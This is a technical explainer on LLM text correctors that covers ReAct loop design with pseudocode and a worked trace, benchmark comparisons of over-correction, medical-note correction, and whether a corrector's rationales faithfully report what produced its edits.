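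The evidence that a critic helps is weak. On 32 test examples, adding a critic raised an automatic judge's average score from 3.25 to 3.44 out of 5. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy give a range of 2.87 to 4.00 for the 3.44 average, so the gain could easily be chance. Only one more example had an exactly correct summary line.

A critic could also make over-correction worse. In Kai and colleagues' two-pass system, the second round of correction added more needless edits. A safer design would let the critic reject an edit or send it back with a reason, but not propose edits of its own.

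### When to stop

Letting the model decide when to stop is the simplest option, but it may stop before it has checked everything. The proofreading agent stops when every task on its list is marked as completed. This is easier to check, although the model writes the list and marks the tasks itself. A program can at least keep a factual task open if the trace contains no search for it.

Zhu and colleagues' agent rescans the transcript after each round of edits, because a term it has recovered may help it correct other passages. It stops when a scan finds nothing new. Repeated scans of a nearly clean text could lead to over-correction, so the agent also keeps a record of phrases it has decided to leave alone, with its reasons.

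Every loop also needs a hard limit. Zhu and colleagues allow 32 rounds or 48 accepted edits per recording, and the newswriting benchmark allows 20 operations, including failed ones. If a corrector reaches its limit, it should return the edits it has stored and list the unfinished tasks, so the user knows which parts it didn't check.

The pseudocode below combines these choices. The to-do list and the anchor test come from the proofreading agent, and the explicit decision to keep a phrase comes from the transcript corrector.

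```
source = the original text, which never changes
tasks = [], edits = [], trace = []

repeat at most MAX_STEPS times:
    thought, action = model(prompt, source, tasks, edits, trace)

    if action is plan(list):
        tasks = list
        result = "tasks open: " + number of tasks
    else if action is search(query):
        result = top 3 snippets with title and date
    else if action is edit(task, anchor, new):
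        n = number of times anchor occurs in source
        if n == 0:             result = "error: anchor not found"
        else if n > 1:         result = "error: anchor occurs n times"
        else if new == anchor: result = "error: no change"
        else if it overlaps a stored edit:
                               result = "error: overlap"
        else:
            store (start, end, old, new) for the words that differ
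            close task
            result = "stored"
    else if action is keep(task):
        close task
        result = "kept"
    else if action is finish:
        if no task is open: leave the loop
        result = "error: tasks still open"
    else:
        result = "error: unknown action"

    add thought, action and result to trace

let a critic reject edits, but not add any
apply the remaining edits to source, from last to first
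return the new text, the trace and any open tasks
```

### A worked trace

In this invented example, the corrector receives a short text about a railway bridge in Scotland:

> The trains that cross the Forth Bridge has a fine view of the firth. The bridge has carried them since 1980, and its steel still wants painting.

The verb in the first sentence is wrong, and so is the year. "Wants painting" is correct British English for "needs painting", but a corrector might well treat it as a mistake.

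| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first verb may not agree with its subject. The year needs a source. "Wants painting" is unusual. | plan: (1) check the verb in "has a fine view"; (2) check the year the bridge opened to trains; (3) check "wants painting" | Tasks open: 3 |
| 2 | The subject is "trains", which is plural, so the verb should be "have". | edit, task 1: "has" → "have" | Error: anchor occurs 2 times |
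| 3 | The second "has" is correct. A longer quotation will pick out the first. | edit, task 1: "has a fine view" → "have a fine view" | Stored: (39, 42, "has", "have") |
| 4 | The year should come from a source. | search: "Forth Bridge railway opening year" | (a) The Forth Bridge opened to trains in March 1890. (b) The Forth Road Bridge opened in 1964. |
| 5 | Result (b) is about a different bridge. Result (a) gives 1890, and the text has two digits swapped. | edit, task 2: "1980" → "1890" | Stored: (103, 107, "1980", "1890") |
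| 6 | "Wants" can mean "needs" in British English, so the phrase is correct. | keep, task 3 | Kept |
| 7 | No tasks remain. | finish | Loop ends |

The program then returns the corrected text:

Train passengers crossing the Forth Bridge have a fine view of the firth. The bridge has carried trains since 1890, and its steel still needs painting.

Without the keep action, the trace would contain no decision about "wants painting", and a reader couldn't tell whether the model had judged the phrase correct or missed it. The thought in step 5 is easy to check against the search results in step 4, but the thought in step 6 is harder to check because it rests on the model's own knowledge of British English. It gives a good reason for keeping the phrase, but that may not be why the model kept it.

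### Faults and how they show in the trace

Five faults are common enough to plan for:

| Fault | What the trace shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost anchor | An error because the quoted words are missing or repeated | Show the source again and ask for a longer quotation |
| Format error | An action that the program can't read, or a comment inside the replacement text | Make the model fill in a fixed form |
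| Loop | The same thought, action and error several times in a row | Leave the text unchanged after two or three attempts and report the task as unfinished |
| Drift from the instructions | Edits that belong to no task, reasons such as "more formal", or facts settled without a search | Repeat the rules and refuse edits without a task |
| Shifted positions | Nothing unusual, because every edit reports success | Record positions in the unchanged source and apply the edits from last to first |

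Failed attempts to find anchor text can use up most of a run. In the newswriting benchmark, Llama 4 Scout averaged about five failed insertions per article and fewer than one successful one, even though it received an error message after each failure. In a corrector, one likely cause is that the model quotes the corrected text while the tool searches the original.

A fixed output structure prevents most format errors. Karpo and Chernodub had every model return its corrections in a set structure, which a program checked. But the structure can't guarantee what goes into each field. A replacement such as "have (plural subject)" would pass the check and put the comment into the document. In the prompts for their simpler systems, Kai and colleagues explicitly forbid explanations in the replacement field.

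Drift is harder to catch because each step may look reasonable. Kai and colleagues' agent did slightly worse than the simpler system with a single round of searches when it used Qwen3-235B or GLM-4.7, two of the four models they tested. They suspect that longer interactions gave these models more chances to stray from the instructions or break the format.

Shifted positions are the most dangerous fault because they cause no error. In the example above, changing "has" to "have" makes the text one character longer, so the year moves from position 103 to 104. If the program applied the first edit immediately and then used the old position for the second, it would replace the space before the year and the year's first three digits. The sentence would read "The bridge has carried them since18900", while the trace would still record two successful edits.

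## Measuring what the loop gains and costs in correction quality

A ReAct corrector calls the model many times for each paragraph, while an ordinary prompt calls it once. Kai and colleagues measured the benefit of those extra calls by running their proofreading agent and three simpler systems on the same Chinese texts. Search results made the systems much better at correcting factual errors. But letting the model run its own searches in a loop beat a fixed search pipeline for only one of the four models they tried.

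### The test set

The texts total 430,706 characters of professional writing about current affairs, finance, law and medicine. Editors remove most errors before publication, so Kai and colleagues had a language model insert errors into clean text. For language errors, it replaced characters with ones that sound or look alike, dropped or repeated characters, and misused punctuation. For factual errors, it changed details such as a date, a company name or a percentage (98.89% became 98.98%) and left the grammar correct.

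The test set has four parts: one with both language and factual errors (0.72 per 100 characters), one with only language errors (0.47), one with only factual errors (0.33), and one with no errors. A correction counts only if it exactly matches a single reference.

When errors are planted in published text, a search may return the original article with the right figure. A real draft has no published original to find, so the test probably overstates how well every system that searches would correct real drafts. Comparing the agent with the search pipelines is therefore more reliable than comparing either with a plain prompt.

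### A fixed round of searches against a loop

The simplest system is a plain prompt with no outside information. Kai and colleagues also built two *retrieval pipelines*, which search in an order the model can't change. The two-pass pipeline corrects the language, then writes up to three search queries, then corrects the facts. The unified pipeline writes the queries first and then corrects the language and facts together, which takes two model calls instead of three.

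The unified pipeline is the better benchmark for the agent because Kai and colleagues found that correcting in two passes lowered precision. The table gives the overall correction F1 and the share of factual errors each system found.

| Model | F1, unified pipeline | F1, agent | Factual errors found, plain prompt (%) | Found, unified pipeline (%) | Found, agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.27 | 60.51 | 19.4 | 66.2 | 69.0 |
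| Qwen3-235B | 34.66 | 31.70 | 11.0 | 66.2 | 58.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.78 | 61.90 | 34.9 | 72.0 | 57.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65.31 | 64.51 | 28.8 | 65.8 | 69.6 |

A single round of searches raised the share of factual errors found by 37 to 55 percentage points. Replacing that round with a loop raised the share by another 3 or 4 points with DeepSeek and Kimi, but lowered it by 8 with Qwen and 15 with GLM. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having evidence, which doesn't require an agent.

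DeepSeek is the only model with a higher F1 in the loop, by 8 points. Its F1 of 60.51 is still lower than GLM's and Kimi's with the unified pipeline, so changing the model would have helped more than adding the loop. Most of the gain came from outside the factual part of the test set. On the factual part, the agent's recall was only 1.3 points higher than the pipeline's, and its precision 2.9 points higher. A better explanation for the gain is that DeepSeek made many needless edits in the pipeline and fewer in the loop.

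GLM's agent had the opposite problem, finding fewer errors of every kind than the unified pipeline and fewer word, punctuation and grammar errors than the plain prompt. Kimi's agent found more factual errors than its pipeline but fewer punctuation and grammar errors. Its overall score fell by 0.8 points, a gap small enough that another run might reverse it.

For language errors, neither searching nor looping helped consistently. Kimi, for example, found 60% of the punctuation errors with a plain prompt and 54% as an agent. Kai and colleagues suggest that the paragraph itself usually contains enough information to identify language errors, and that search results chosen to verify facts add little.

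Kai and colleagues report that small models, with about 4 billion parameters, still struggle with tools but benefit from a fixed pipeline. It raised the share of factual errors that Qwen3-4B found from 5% to 42%. A model of the same size trained specially for Chinese correction found a third of the word errors, 2% of the punctuation errors and no factual errors.

DeepSeek's published plain-prompt scores are identical for factual and mixed errors, which looks like a copying mistake that carries over into its published average. A reliable measure of DeepSeek's gain over plain prompting would require a corrected version of the paper. The table above is unaffected because its plain-prompt figures come from a separate breakdown by error type.

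### When a spelling error hides a factual one

The mixed part of the test set is difficult partly because one error can hide another. In the medical note, for example, the diagnosis of urethritis is misspelt, but the symptoms point to vaginitis. Once a model has corrected the spelling, the wording gives no sign that the diagnosis is wrong.

Exact-match scoring counts the edit "urethritis" as a false positive because it doesn't match the reference, and the missing "vaginitis" as a false negative. An editor may be worse off than the score reflects, because the edit removes a misspelling that was a sign someone had written the line carelessly.

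A to-do list could help by separating the task of checking the diagnosis from that of checking its spelling. But the model has to recognise the diagnosis as something to check. The agent's prompt defines checkable facts mainly as dates, numbers, names, job titles and policies, and a diagnosis doesn't fit that definition well. A search for "urethritis" wouldn't reveal the error either, because the illness exists. The model has to compare the diagnosis with the symptoms in the note, so the task should specify that comparison.

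### Needless edits on clean text

The clean part of the test set gives the most direct measure of over-correction, because every edit there is needless. These are the edits per 100 characters:

| Model | Plain prompt | Two-pass pipeline | Unified pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
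| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Kai and colleagues emphasise that the agent cut DeepSeek's rate of needless edits by 64% compared with the unified pipeline, from 1.09 to 0.39 per 100 characters. But DeepSeek's rate was only 0.46 with a plain prompt. Most of the reduction undoes an increase that came with retrieval, and the agent improved on the plain prompt by about 15%. Qwen's agent made 0.87 needless edits per 100 characters, two and a half times as many as Qwen made with a plain prompt. That is about four changes to already correct text in a paragraph of average length.

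GLM's agent made the fewest needless edits, at 0.15. It also missed more real errors, so some of that difference probably comes from editing less overall, or from failing to save edits with the storage tool, rather than from better judgement. Kimi's agent came closest to a clear success, making slightly fewer needless edits than the plain prompt and finding more than twice as many factual errors.

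Models also fail to adjust how much they edit to the number of errors in the text. With a plain prompt, DeepSeek made 0.68 edits per 100 characters on mixed text and 0.61 on the factual part, although the factual part contains fewer than half as many errors. At that rate, its precision on the factual part couldn't exceed about 54% even if it found every error. Kai and colleagues think models lack a stable standard for whether something needs changing, and look for changes to make because the task is to correct errors.

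The vague reasons, such as "more formal" or "more standard", fit that account because they don't identify a rule that the original broke and could justify changing almost any sentence. A program could reject edits with such reasons or send them to a person for review. That would catch the careless cases, but a model can also cite a specific rule for an edit that was only a matter of taste.

Over-correction may be worse in specialist writing. *ScholarGEC*, a study of Chinese academic papers, attributes it partly to models' incomplete knowledge of each discipline's vocabulary. A search could help by showing that an odd-looking term is standard in the field.

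### Whether planning causes the restraint

Kai and colleagues credit the agent's low edit rates to its to-do list, but they report no test of the agent without the list.

Qwen's results count against the simple form of this explanation, because its agent had the same list and rules and still made 0.87 needless edits. If planning does restrain models, it restrains only those that follow the plan.

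Other differences between the systems could explain the lower rates of the other three. The agent's prompt is stricter and describes any change to correct content as a "system-level failure", while the simpler prompts only state a principle of minimal editing. The storage tool also discards edits that it can't place, so some needless edits may never reach the text. The agent receives search results only when it calls for a search, whereas the pipeline puts them all into the context before the model starts correcting. This last difference could explain DeepSeek's figures particularly well, since its needless edits more than doubled when the pipeline added search results.

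### Cheaper ways to limit over-correction

A builder who mainly wants fewer needless edits can start with the prompt. Karpo and Chernodub, whose best prompt nearly matched the best specially trained model on learner English, measured the effect of each part of the prompt. An instruction to make only minimal edits had the largest effect. It raised F0.5 by 1 to 11 points for six of their seven models, but recall fell by 6 to 22 points. Adding eight worked examples recovered some of the lost recall for most models. Adding a list of the 25 ERRANT error types to the examples helped only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro.

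They then varied the number of sentences in each request from 1 to 120. Gemini 3.1-Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when given one at a time and 51% when given 120. Larger batches raised precision and lowered recall. For the strongest models, the two effects nearly cancelled out in F0.5, which had a shallow peak at 15 sentences. Batching therefore makes a model change fewer sentences without clearly making it more accurate. For a proofreader who values recall as much as precision, lower cost may be the only benefit.

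In the last step, Claude Opus 4.6 revised the prompts one change at a time, keeping only changes that raised the score on development data. For Gemini 3.1-Pro, instructions, examples and batching together added about 21 points of precision on the main test, and the revised prompt added another 8. These revisions don't transfer reliably between models. The prompt revised for Gemini 3-Flash cut the recall of the small open model Qwen3-8B to 7%. With a prompt revised for it, Qwen3-8B scored 68.8 in a single run, about the same as Goto and colleagues got with it by voting over eight runs.

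All of this evidence comes from English learner essays, with one run per configuration and batches of unrelated sentences. In the Chinese tests, the plain prompt already included an instruction to make minimal edits, and the models still made 0.33 to 0.46 needless edits per 100 characters. But that prompt contained no worked examples. Adding a few examples of sentences that need no change requires no extra calls, so it is worth trying before building an agent.

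Combining different models looks less promising for grammar. Labib and colleagues tried several ways of combining GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, and none did significantly better than a fine-tuned GPT-4o alone. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same types of error, so a critic built on a different model may miss the same errors as the corrector.

### What a single reference misses

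The Chinese scores use only one reference per text, so they penalise any other valid correction. In a re-evaluation of GPT-4o's disputed corrections, 74% were at least as good as the reference, which suggests how large this effect can be. That figure comes from a fine-tuned model correcting English learner essays, so it can't be used to adjust other scores. It is also approximate, because human experts agreed with the two automatic judges 82% of the time when the judges agreed with each other.

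The false correction rate varies by error type. Labib and colleagues found that fine-tuned GPT-4o had a rate of 7% for spelling, but more than 50% where it added a missing adverb or adjective. A misspelt word usually has one right form, while an adverb is often optional. More than one verb tense can also be correct, as in "people suffer" and "people are suffering".

This affects factual errors less, because a fine or a date normally has one correct value. It affects punctuation errors more because, as Kai and colleagues point out, they are often one character long, so a correction that starts one character too early fails to match. They also note that many of the planted grammar and punctuation errors break rules that native speakers overlook, such as the rule against a comma between consecutive book titles.

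The agent and the pipelines are scored against the same references, so strict scoring probably doesn't explain an 8-point gap between them, though it could easily explain a one-point gap. The clean texts avoid most of this problem because they have no reference corrections that an edit could fail to match. A builder comparing two correctors should always include some clean texts.

### Medical notes

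Medical notes require a different kind of factual correction, in which much of the evidence is already in the text. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,848 clinical texts, most of them adapted from medical exam questions and 488 from real hospital notes. Each text is either correct or contains one planted error in the diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step or cause of infection. In the hospital notes, every planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, so a reader with medical knowledge can find these errors without a search.

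The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and none of them used tools. The reasoning model o1-preview flagged about 95% of the notes that contained errors, more than either of two doctors who did the same task. But its overall accuracy in separating faulty notes from correct ones was only 67%, so it must also have flagged about 62% of the correct notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged only 63% of the faulty notes, but it also flagged only about 22% of the correct ones, and its accuracy was 70%. The doctors' accuracy was 80% and 72% on a subset of the notes.

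The study also shows that automatic scores can be a poor measure of correction quality. Ben Abacha and colleagues scored each corrected sentence by its similarity to a reference sentence. The doctor who was best at detecting errors received 0.45 out of 1 for corrections, and the other doctor received 0.71. The researchers attribute part of such gaps to differences in style and to synonyms. In one note, several models wrote "X-linked agammaglobulinemia" where the reference had "Bruton agammaglobulinemia", another name for the same disease. Claude scored 0.28, possibly in part because it often added an explanation to its correction.

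A wrong correction can also get a high similarity score. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that attributes a patient's symptoms to hepatitis A when the reference names the parasite *Schistosoma mansoni*. Every other word matches, so an ordinary similarity score is high. The paper's alternative metric gives extra weight to the share of key medical terms that the correction gets right. It would penalize the wrong organism, but it could also penalize a synonym.

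The system is a fixed sequence of model calls rather than a ReAct loop, and it retrieves no outside evidence. Two calls independently check whether a note contains an error, and two more locate the faulty sentence. If either pair disagrees, a third call resolves the disagreement using both sets of reasons and confidence scores. A final call writes the correction. Correcting a note therefore takes five to seven calls, while a note that both detection calls classify as clean takes only two.

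This system raised error-detection accuracy for all six models on the same benchmark. The best, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, went from 69.6% to 77.0%. The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. Ma and colleagues report that their system raised GPT-4o-mini from 53.9% to 69.5%, but Ben Abacha and colleagues had already measured 60.9% for that model with an ordinary prompt. Against that higher baseline, the gain shrinks from 16 points to 9.

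Much of the improvement in locating the faulty sentence may come from having the system quote the sentence instead of giving its number. An ordinary single-call corrector can also do this. When the system wrote out the sentence and a program found the closest match in the note, Gemini 2.0 Flash located 61% of the errors. When it had to give the sentence's number, it located 36%, fewer than the 41.5% reported for the plain model. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern.

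Showing the reasons to a third call helped more than a simple vote. It raised GPT-4o-mini's detection accuracy from 65.3% to 69.5%, and Gemini's from 69.3% to 71.3%. For errors that can be detected from the text alone, a second opinion on disputed cases may be a better use of extra calls than a search.

### When the loop is worth its calls

The amount of computation a loop needs depends mostly on how many facts the text contains. For a paragraph with five facts to check, an agent that uses one tool at a time needs at least seven calls: one to plan, five to search and one to finish. Each stored edit may add another call, and the model processes a longer context with each call. The unified pipeline always needs two calls, and a batched grammar prompt corrects 15 sentences in one call.

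For grammar, spelling and punctuation, the evidence favours a single prompt with tight instructions and examples. For a text with only a few checkable facts, a fixed round of searches gives most of the benefit. But the pipeline in the Chinese tests writes at most three queries, so it leaves most of the figures in a ten-figure paragraph unchecked unless one search happens to cover several.

The loop has an advantage when a text contains many facts, when sources disagree, or when the right second search depends on the result of the first. It still needs a model that follows instructions over many steps and uses tools reliably. A model's general quality doesn't reliably predict this, since GLM-4.7 scored highest of the four models in the unified pipeline but lost almost 4 points in the loop. Newer models may do better, but the only way to know is to run the same model in both systems.

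A mixed design would send every paragraph through the plain prompt and start the loop only for paragraphs that contain facts worth checking. Before adopting it, the builder should test the plain prompt, the pipeline and the loop on text from the intended field, including paragraphs without errors, and record how many errors each one fixes, how many needless edits it makes and how many calls it uses.

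## Deciding what a faithful explanation of an edit would be

A corrector can fix most errors, leave clean text alone and still give reasons that did not influence its edits. To test for this, researchers first have to define a faithful explanation. In text correction, they use "faithful" for several properties, so a good result on one can be mistaken for a good result on another.

*CSRP*, which describes a Chinese corrector trained to write a rationale before each correction, uses "faithfulness" in two senses. In the introduction, it means minimal editing, which preserves what the writer meant. This is a property of the correction, so even a corrector that explains nothing can have it. Later, the paper calls a rationale "linguistically faithful" if experts find it linguistically sound. In *EXCGEC*, a benchmark for explained corrections of Chinese, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2024) call an explanation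 faithful if it is "targeted to a specific edit". The sense that matters to an auditor is a different one, *process faithfulness*, in which the explanation reports what produced the edit.

### Four meanings applied to one edit

In an invented example, a corrector changes "The new drugs combats the infection" to "The new drugs combat the infection" and explains that "drugs" is plural, so the verb should be "combat". Suppose, however, that the plural subject had no influence on the edit, and that the corrector chose "combat" only because that form was much more common in its training text.

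| Meaning of "faithful" | Question | Answer for this edit |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the source | Does the correction keep the writer's meaning and change no more than it must? | Yes, it removes one letter |
| Fits the edit | Does the explanation describe the change that the corrector made? | Yes, it covers the change of verb form |
| Linguistically correct | Is the grammar in the explanation right? | Yes, a plural subject takes "combat" |
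| Process-faithful | Does the explanation report what produced the edit? | No, word frequency produced it |

The last answer affects what the corrector will do next. "The new drug combats the infection" is correct, and anyone who believed the explanation would expect the corrector to leave it alone. A corrector that follows word frequency would change "combats" to "combat" again and introduce an error.

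Language models show this kind of frequency effect. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) trained several copies of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia. "Combat" occurred 102 times as often as "combats" in that text, partly because it is also a noun. The researchers gave BERT grammatical but meaningless sentences with the verb hidden and checked which form it rated more likely. BERT chose the wrong form 62.5% of the time when that form was at least 16 times as common as the right one, compared with 2.2% when the right form was at least 16 times as common.

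BERT had also learned something like the rule. On natural sentences, it made errors on only 8.8% of subject–verb pairs that had never occurred together in training, compared with 3.3% of pairs that had. Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT generally applies the agreement rule but can't always overcome a strong bias toward the more common verb form. BERT is far smaller than current models, and it was filling gaps rather than correcting text, so these error rates don't apply to current correctors. But if a corrector works similarly, a faithful explanation of the edit might have to mention both the plural subject and the frequency of "combat".

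An explanation can also be process-faithful but wrong about grammar. An appendix to *CSRP* lists as an error a sentence that pairs the Chinese words for "although" and "but", and the correction deletes "but" as redundant. The pairing is actually standard Chinese. If a corrector learned this false rule and applied it, an explanation that cited the rule would mislead a learner but accurately report why the corrector made the edit.

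### Definitions and criteria

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definition of an explanation's faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". It contrasts this with *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Language models are particularly good at producing plausible explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes this to training on huge amounts of human writing and then on human feedback, which teaches models to produce reasoning that looks like a person's.

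Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation should play no part in measuring its faithfulness. Someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A grammar teacher can confirm that plural subjects take "combat", but can't know whether the corrector used that rule. For a similar reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that compare a model's explanations with ones written by people. The human-written explanations show what the model should have considered, but a faithful explanation of a wrong edit has to report the wrong considerations behind it.

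They also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because highlighted punctuation would warn them of bad answers, even though the highlights never show how the model reached an answer. Similarly, if a model gave vague reasons for weak edits, the vagueness could help an editor spot those edits even if the reasons were unfaithful.

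*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out three criteria that a faithful chain of thought must meet. It must be *procedurally sound*, following the proper standards of reasoning for the task. It must be *causally relevant*, and a statement is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would not change the answer. It must also be *complete*, disclosing everything relevant that influenced the answer. The criteria don't require a description of every internal computation, only enough for a reader to understand or predict what the model does.

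The explanation of "combat" is sound but neither causally relevant nor complete. The edit would have been the same if the explanation had said that "drugs" is singular, and the explanation leaves out word frequency. The false rule about "although" and "but" is causally relevant, and complete if nothing else influenced the edit, but it isn't sound. Barez and colleagues would therefore call that explanation unfaithful, while it is faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Keeping soundness separate is more useful for judging a corrector, because a developer needs an accurate report of a bad rule to find the fault, and a combined verdict would put that report in the same category as an invented reason.

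Causal relevance is easier to test than completeness, and the two are easily confused. Barez and colleagues point out that reasoning can influence an answer while omitting other influences. If the plural subject and the frequency of "combat" both influenced the corrector's edit, an explanation that mentioned only the plural subject would be true but incomplete. A reader who relied on it would be surprised if the corrector also changed "The new drug combats", where the subject is singular.

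Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured by degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so all of them would fail a strict yes-or-no test. They suggest asking whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. A corrector's agreement rules might be fairly faithful for verbs whose two forms are about equally common, but much less so for "combat".

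One practical measure of how faithful an explanation is is whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which didn't test text correction, had other models predict how a model would answer a changed question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the strongest predictors and 11 to 12 for smaller open models, so they do carry information about the model's behaviour. But a partly true explanation can also help with prediction, as the agreement rule would for most verbs. No one can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test relies on an indirect measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these measures rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

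### The 95.2% figure in CSRP

A larger model, Qwen-Plus, generated the rationales used to train the CSRP corrector. Each rationale gives the type of error and a reason for the correction. In one example, the writer has used the wrong first character in the word for "apple". The rationale explains that the wrong character looks like the right one and that the word as written doesn't exist.

Three PhD-level annotators with expertise in Chinese linguistics judged 1,000 of these rationales, and a majority found 95.2% of them faithful. They checked whether each rationale identified the root cause of the error, was logically complete and free of invented rules, and pointed to a part of the text that matched the correction. These criteria cover linguistic correctness and fit to the edit. "Root cause" here means the cause of the mistake in the text, and none of the criteria covers what caused the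 corrector's edit.

Even the cause of the writer's mistake is partly a guess. The writer may have confused the two characters in the "apple" example because they also sound the same. *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* handles this more carefully. When the form of a German article could be wrong because of gender, case or both, the explanation includes both possible reasons rather than a guess about what the learner was thinking.

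The rationales couldn't have recorded the corrector's decisions, because a different model, Qwen-Plus, wrote them. Qwen-Plus saw both the faulty sentence and the *gold correction*, the reference answer, and only had to supply the reasoning between the two. *CSRP* explains that Qwen-Plus tends to over-correct when it has to find the correction itself. Each rationale is therefore a *post-hoc explanation*, written after the correction was settled. One passage in the appendix describes a different procedure, in which Qwen-Plus saw only the faulty sentence and a filter then compared its correction with the gold one. Rationales produced that way might reflect how Qwen-Plus decides, but not how the corrector does.

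The annotators also judged the training data, not the rationales that the corrector writes for new sentences. The corrector may have learned to reason in the way its training rationales describe, or it may have learned to produce similar text next to edits that it makes for other reasons. The last stage of training favours neither outcome, because its reward depends on how close the corrected sentence is to the gold correction and how much the corrector changed to get there. A rationale that played no part in the edit would not lower the reward.

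### Why higher accuracy doesn't settle the question

*CSRP* does show that the rationales were useful. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the corrector reached an F0.5 of 42.64 when trained without rationales and 45.45 when trained with them. Precision rose from 44.90 to 48.73, while recall barely changed. On a separate spelling test, F1 rose from 52.01 to 56.28.

The paper also claims that "faithful" rationales give the corrector a genuine ability to diagnose errors. As evidence, it reports that on sentences needing several changes, the full corrector had a recall of 31.2%, compared with 24.5% for a baseline that had only supervised training. But the full corrector also had extra pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rationales.

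The gain in F0.5 comes from a controlled comparison, but it has at least two possible causes. The corrector may use its rationale when it chooses the edit. Or training on rationales may have taught it more about errors in general, so that it would choose better edits even without writing a rationale first.

In English correction, explanations can raise scores even when they come after the edit. In *Controlled Generation with Prompt Insertion for Natural Language Explanations*, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) added human-written explanations to the worked examples in a prompt, either before or after the corrected sentence. On CoNLL-2014, a standard test of learner English, ChatGPT scored 52.3 without explanations, 55.2 with explanations before the correction and 54.8 with them after it. On W&I, another learner test, the scores were 40.1, 51.2 and 51.5, in the same order. A model that follows the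 examples with explanations last writes its correction first, so its own explanation can't have caused the improvement. The explanations in the worked examples may have made the task clearer.

The position of the example explanations did matter in one comparison, where a model had written them. Placing them before the correction rather than after it raised the W&I score by 2.0 points for ChatGPT and 4.3 for GPT-3.5.

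Those experiments changed the prompt, whereas CSRP changed the training data. The closest parallel for training comes from question answering. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained small models on answers accompanied by a larger model's rationales. These are GPT-2's accuracy scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

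| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.1 |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2 |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9 |
| Answer, then rationale with its words shuffled | 69.6 |
| Rationale with its words shuffled, then answer | 34.6 |

The model improved most when it learned to answer before giving its rationale, and shuffling the words of the rationale removed little of that gain. Training on rationales can therefore improve answers even if the model never reasons before answering. In the last row, however, putting a jumbled rationale before the answer greatly hurt performance. What a model writes first clearly can affect its answer, and the CSRP corrector writes its rationale first.

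Even a rationale that comes before the edit may help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained models from scratch on the step-by-step records of a formal problem solver. Models trained on records unrelated to the problem performed about as well as models trained on correct ones. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a question-answering experiment in which training on incorrect reasoning paired with correct answers gave better results than training on correct reasoning. Neither experiment involved text correction, where a relevant rationale may matter more.

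The CSRP result would be much easier to interpret with two more training runs, one with the rationale after the correction and one with a rationale taken from another sentence. If the gain remained in both runs, the corrector could benefit without reasoning before it edits. If the gain disappeared, the content of the rationale would probably matter to the edits.

Even then, the result would be an average over thousands of sentences. The corrector trained without rationales scored 42.64, so it could make many correct edits without writing any reasons. To find out whether the reason for one edit was faithful, someone has to change that reason and see whether the edit changes.

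### Explaining before or after correcting

Ye and colleagues compared the two orders directly. They trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 6,000 Chinese sentences with corrections and explanations. One version of each model corrected first, and the other explained first. They also gave the explain-first models the reference explanations and asked only for the correction. The table gives the F0.5 of the corrections.

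| Model | Correct, then explain | Explain, then correct | Correct from a reference explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 26.5 | 13.7 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.1 | 7.7 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.7 | 9.6 | 45.5 |

Explaining before correcting cut the scores by half or more and also made the explanations worse. Qwen named the right type of error for 62% of its scorable edits when it corrected first, and for 23% when it explained first. Ye and colleagues think that models of this size have trouble explaining an error without the corrected sentence, and that a bad explanation then interferes with the correction.

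The last column suggests that an explanation placed first can strongly influence the edit. But the reference explanations contain the new wording in special brackets, so the models could have copied much of the correction without following the reasoning.

These results are compatible with the benefit of rationales in CSRP. CSRP compared rationales with no rationales, and its corrector learned from about 269,000 examples after extra pretraining. Larger models also seem less sensitive to the order. Kaneko and Okazaki had people score 200 explanations for *coverage*, meaning whether they mention every correction. ChatGPT scored 71.5 out of 100 when it explained first and 77.5 when it corrected first, while GPT-3.5 scored 69.5 and 72.0. Raters found the content about equally accurate and useful in either order.

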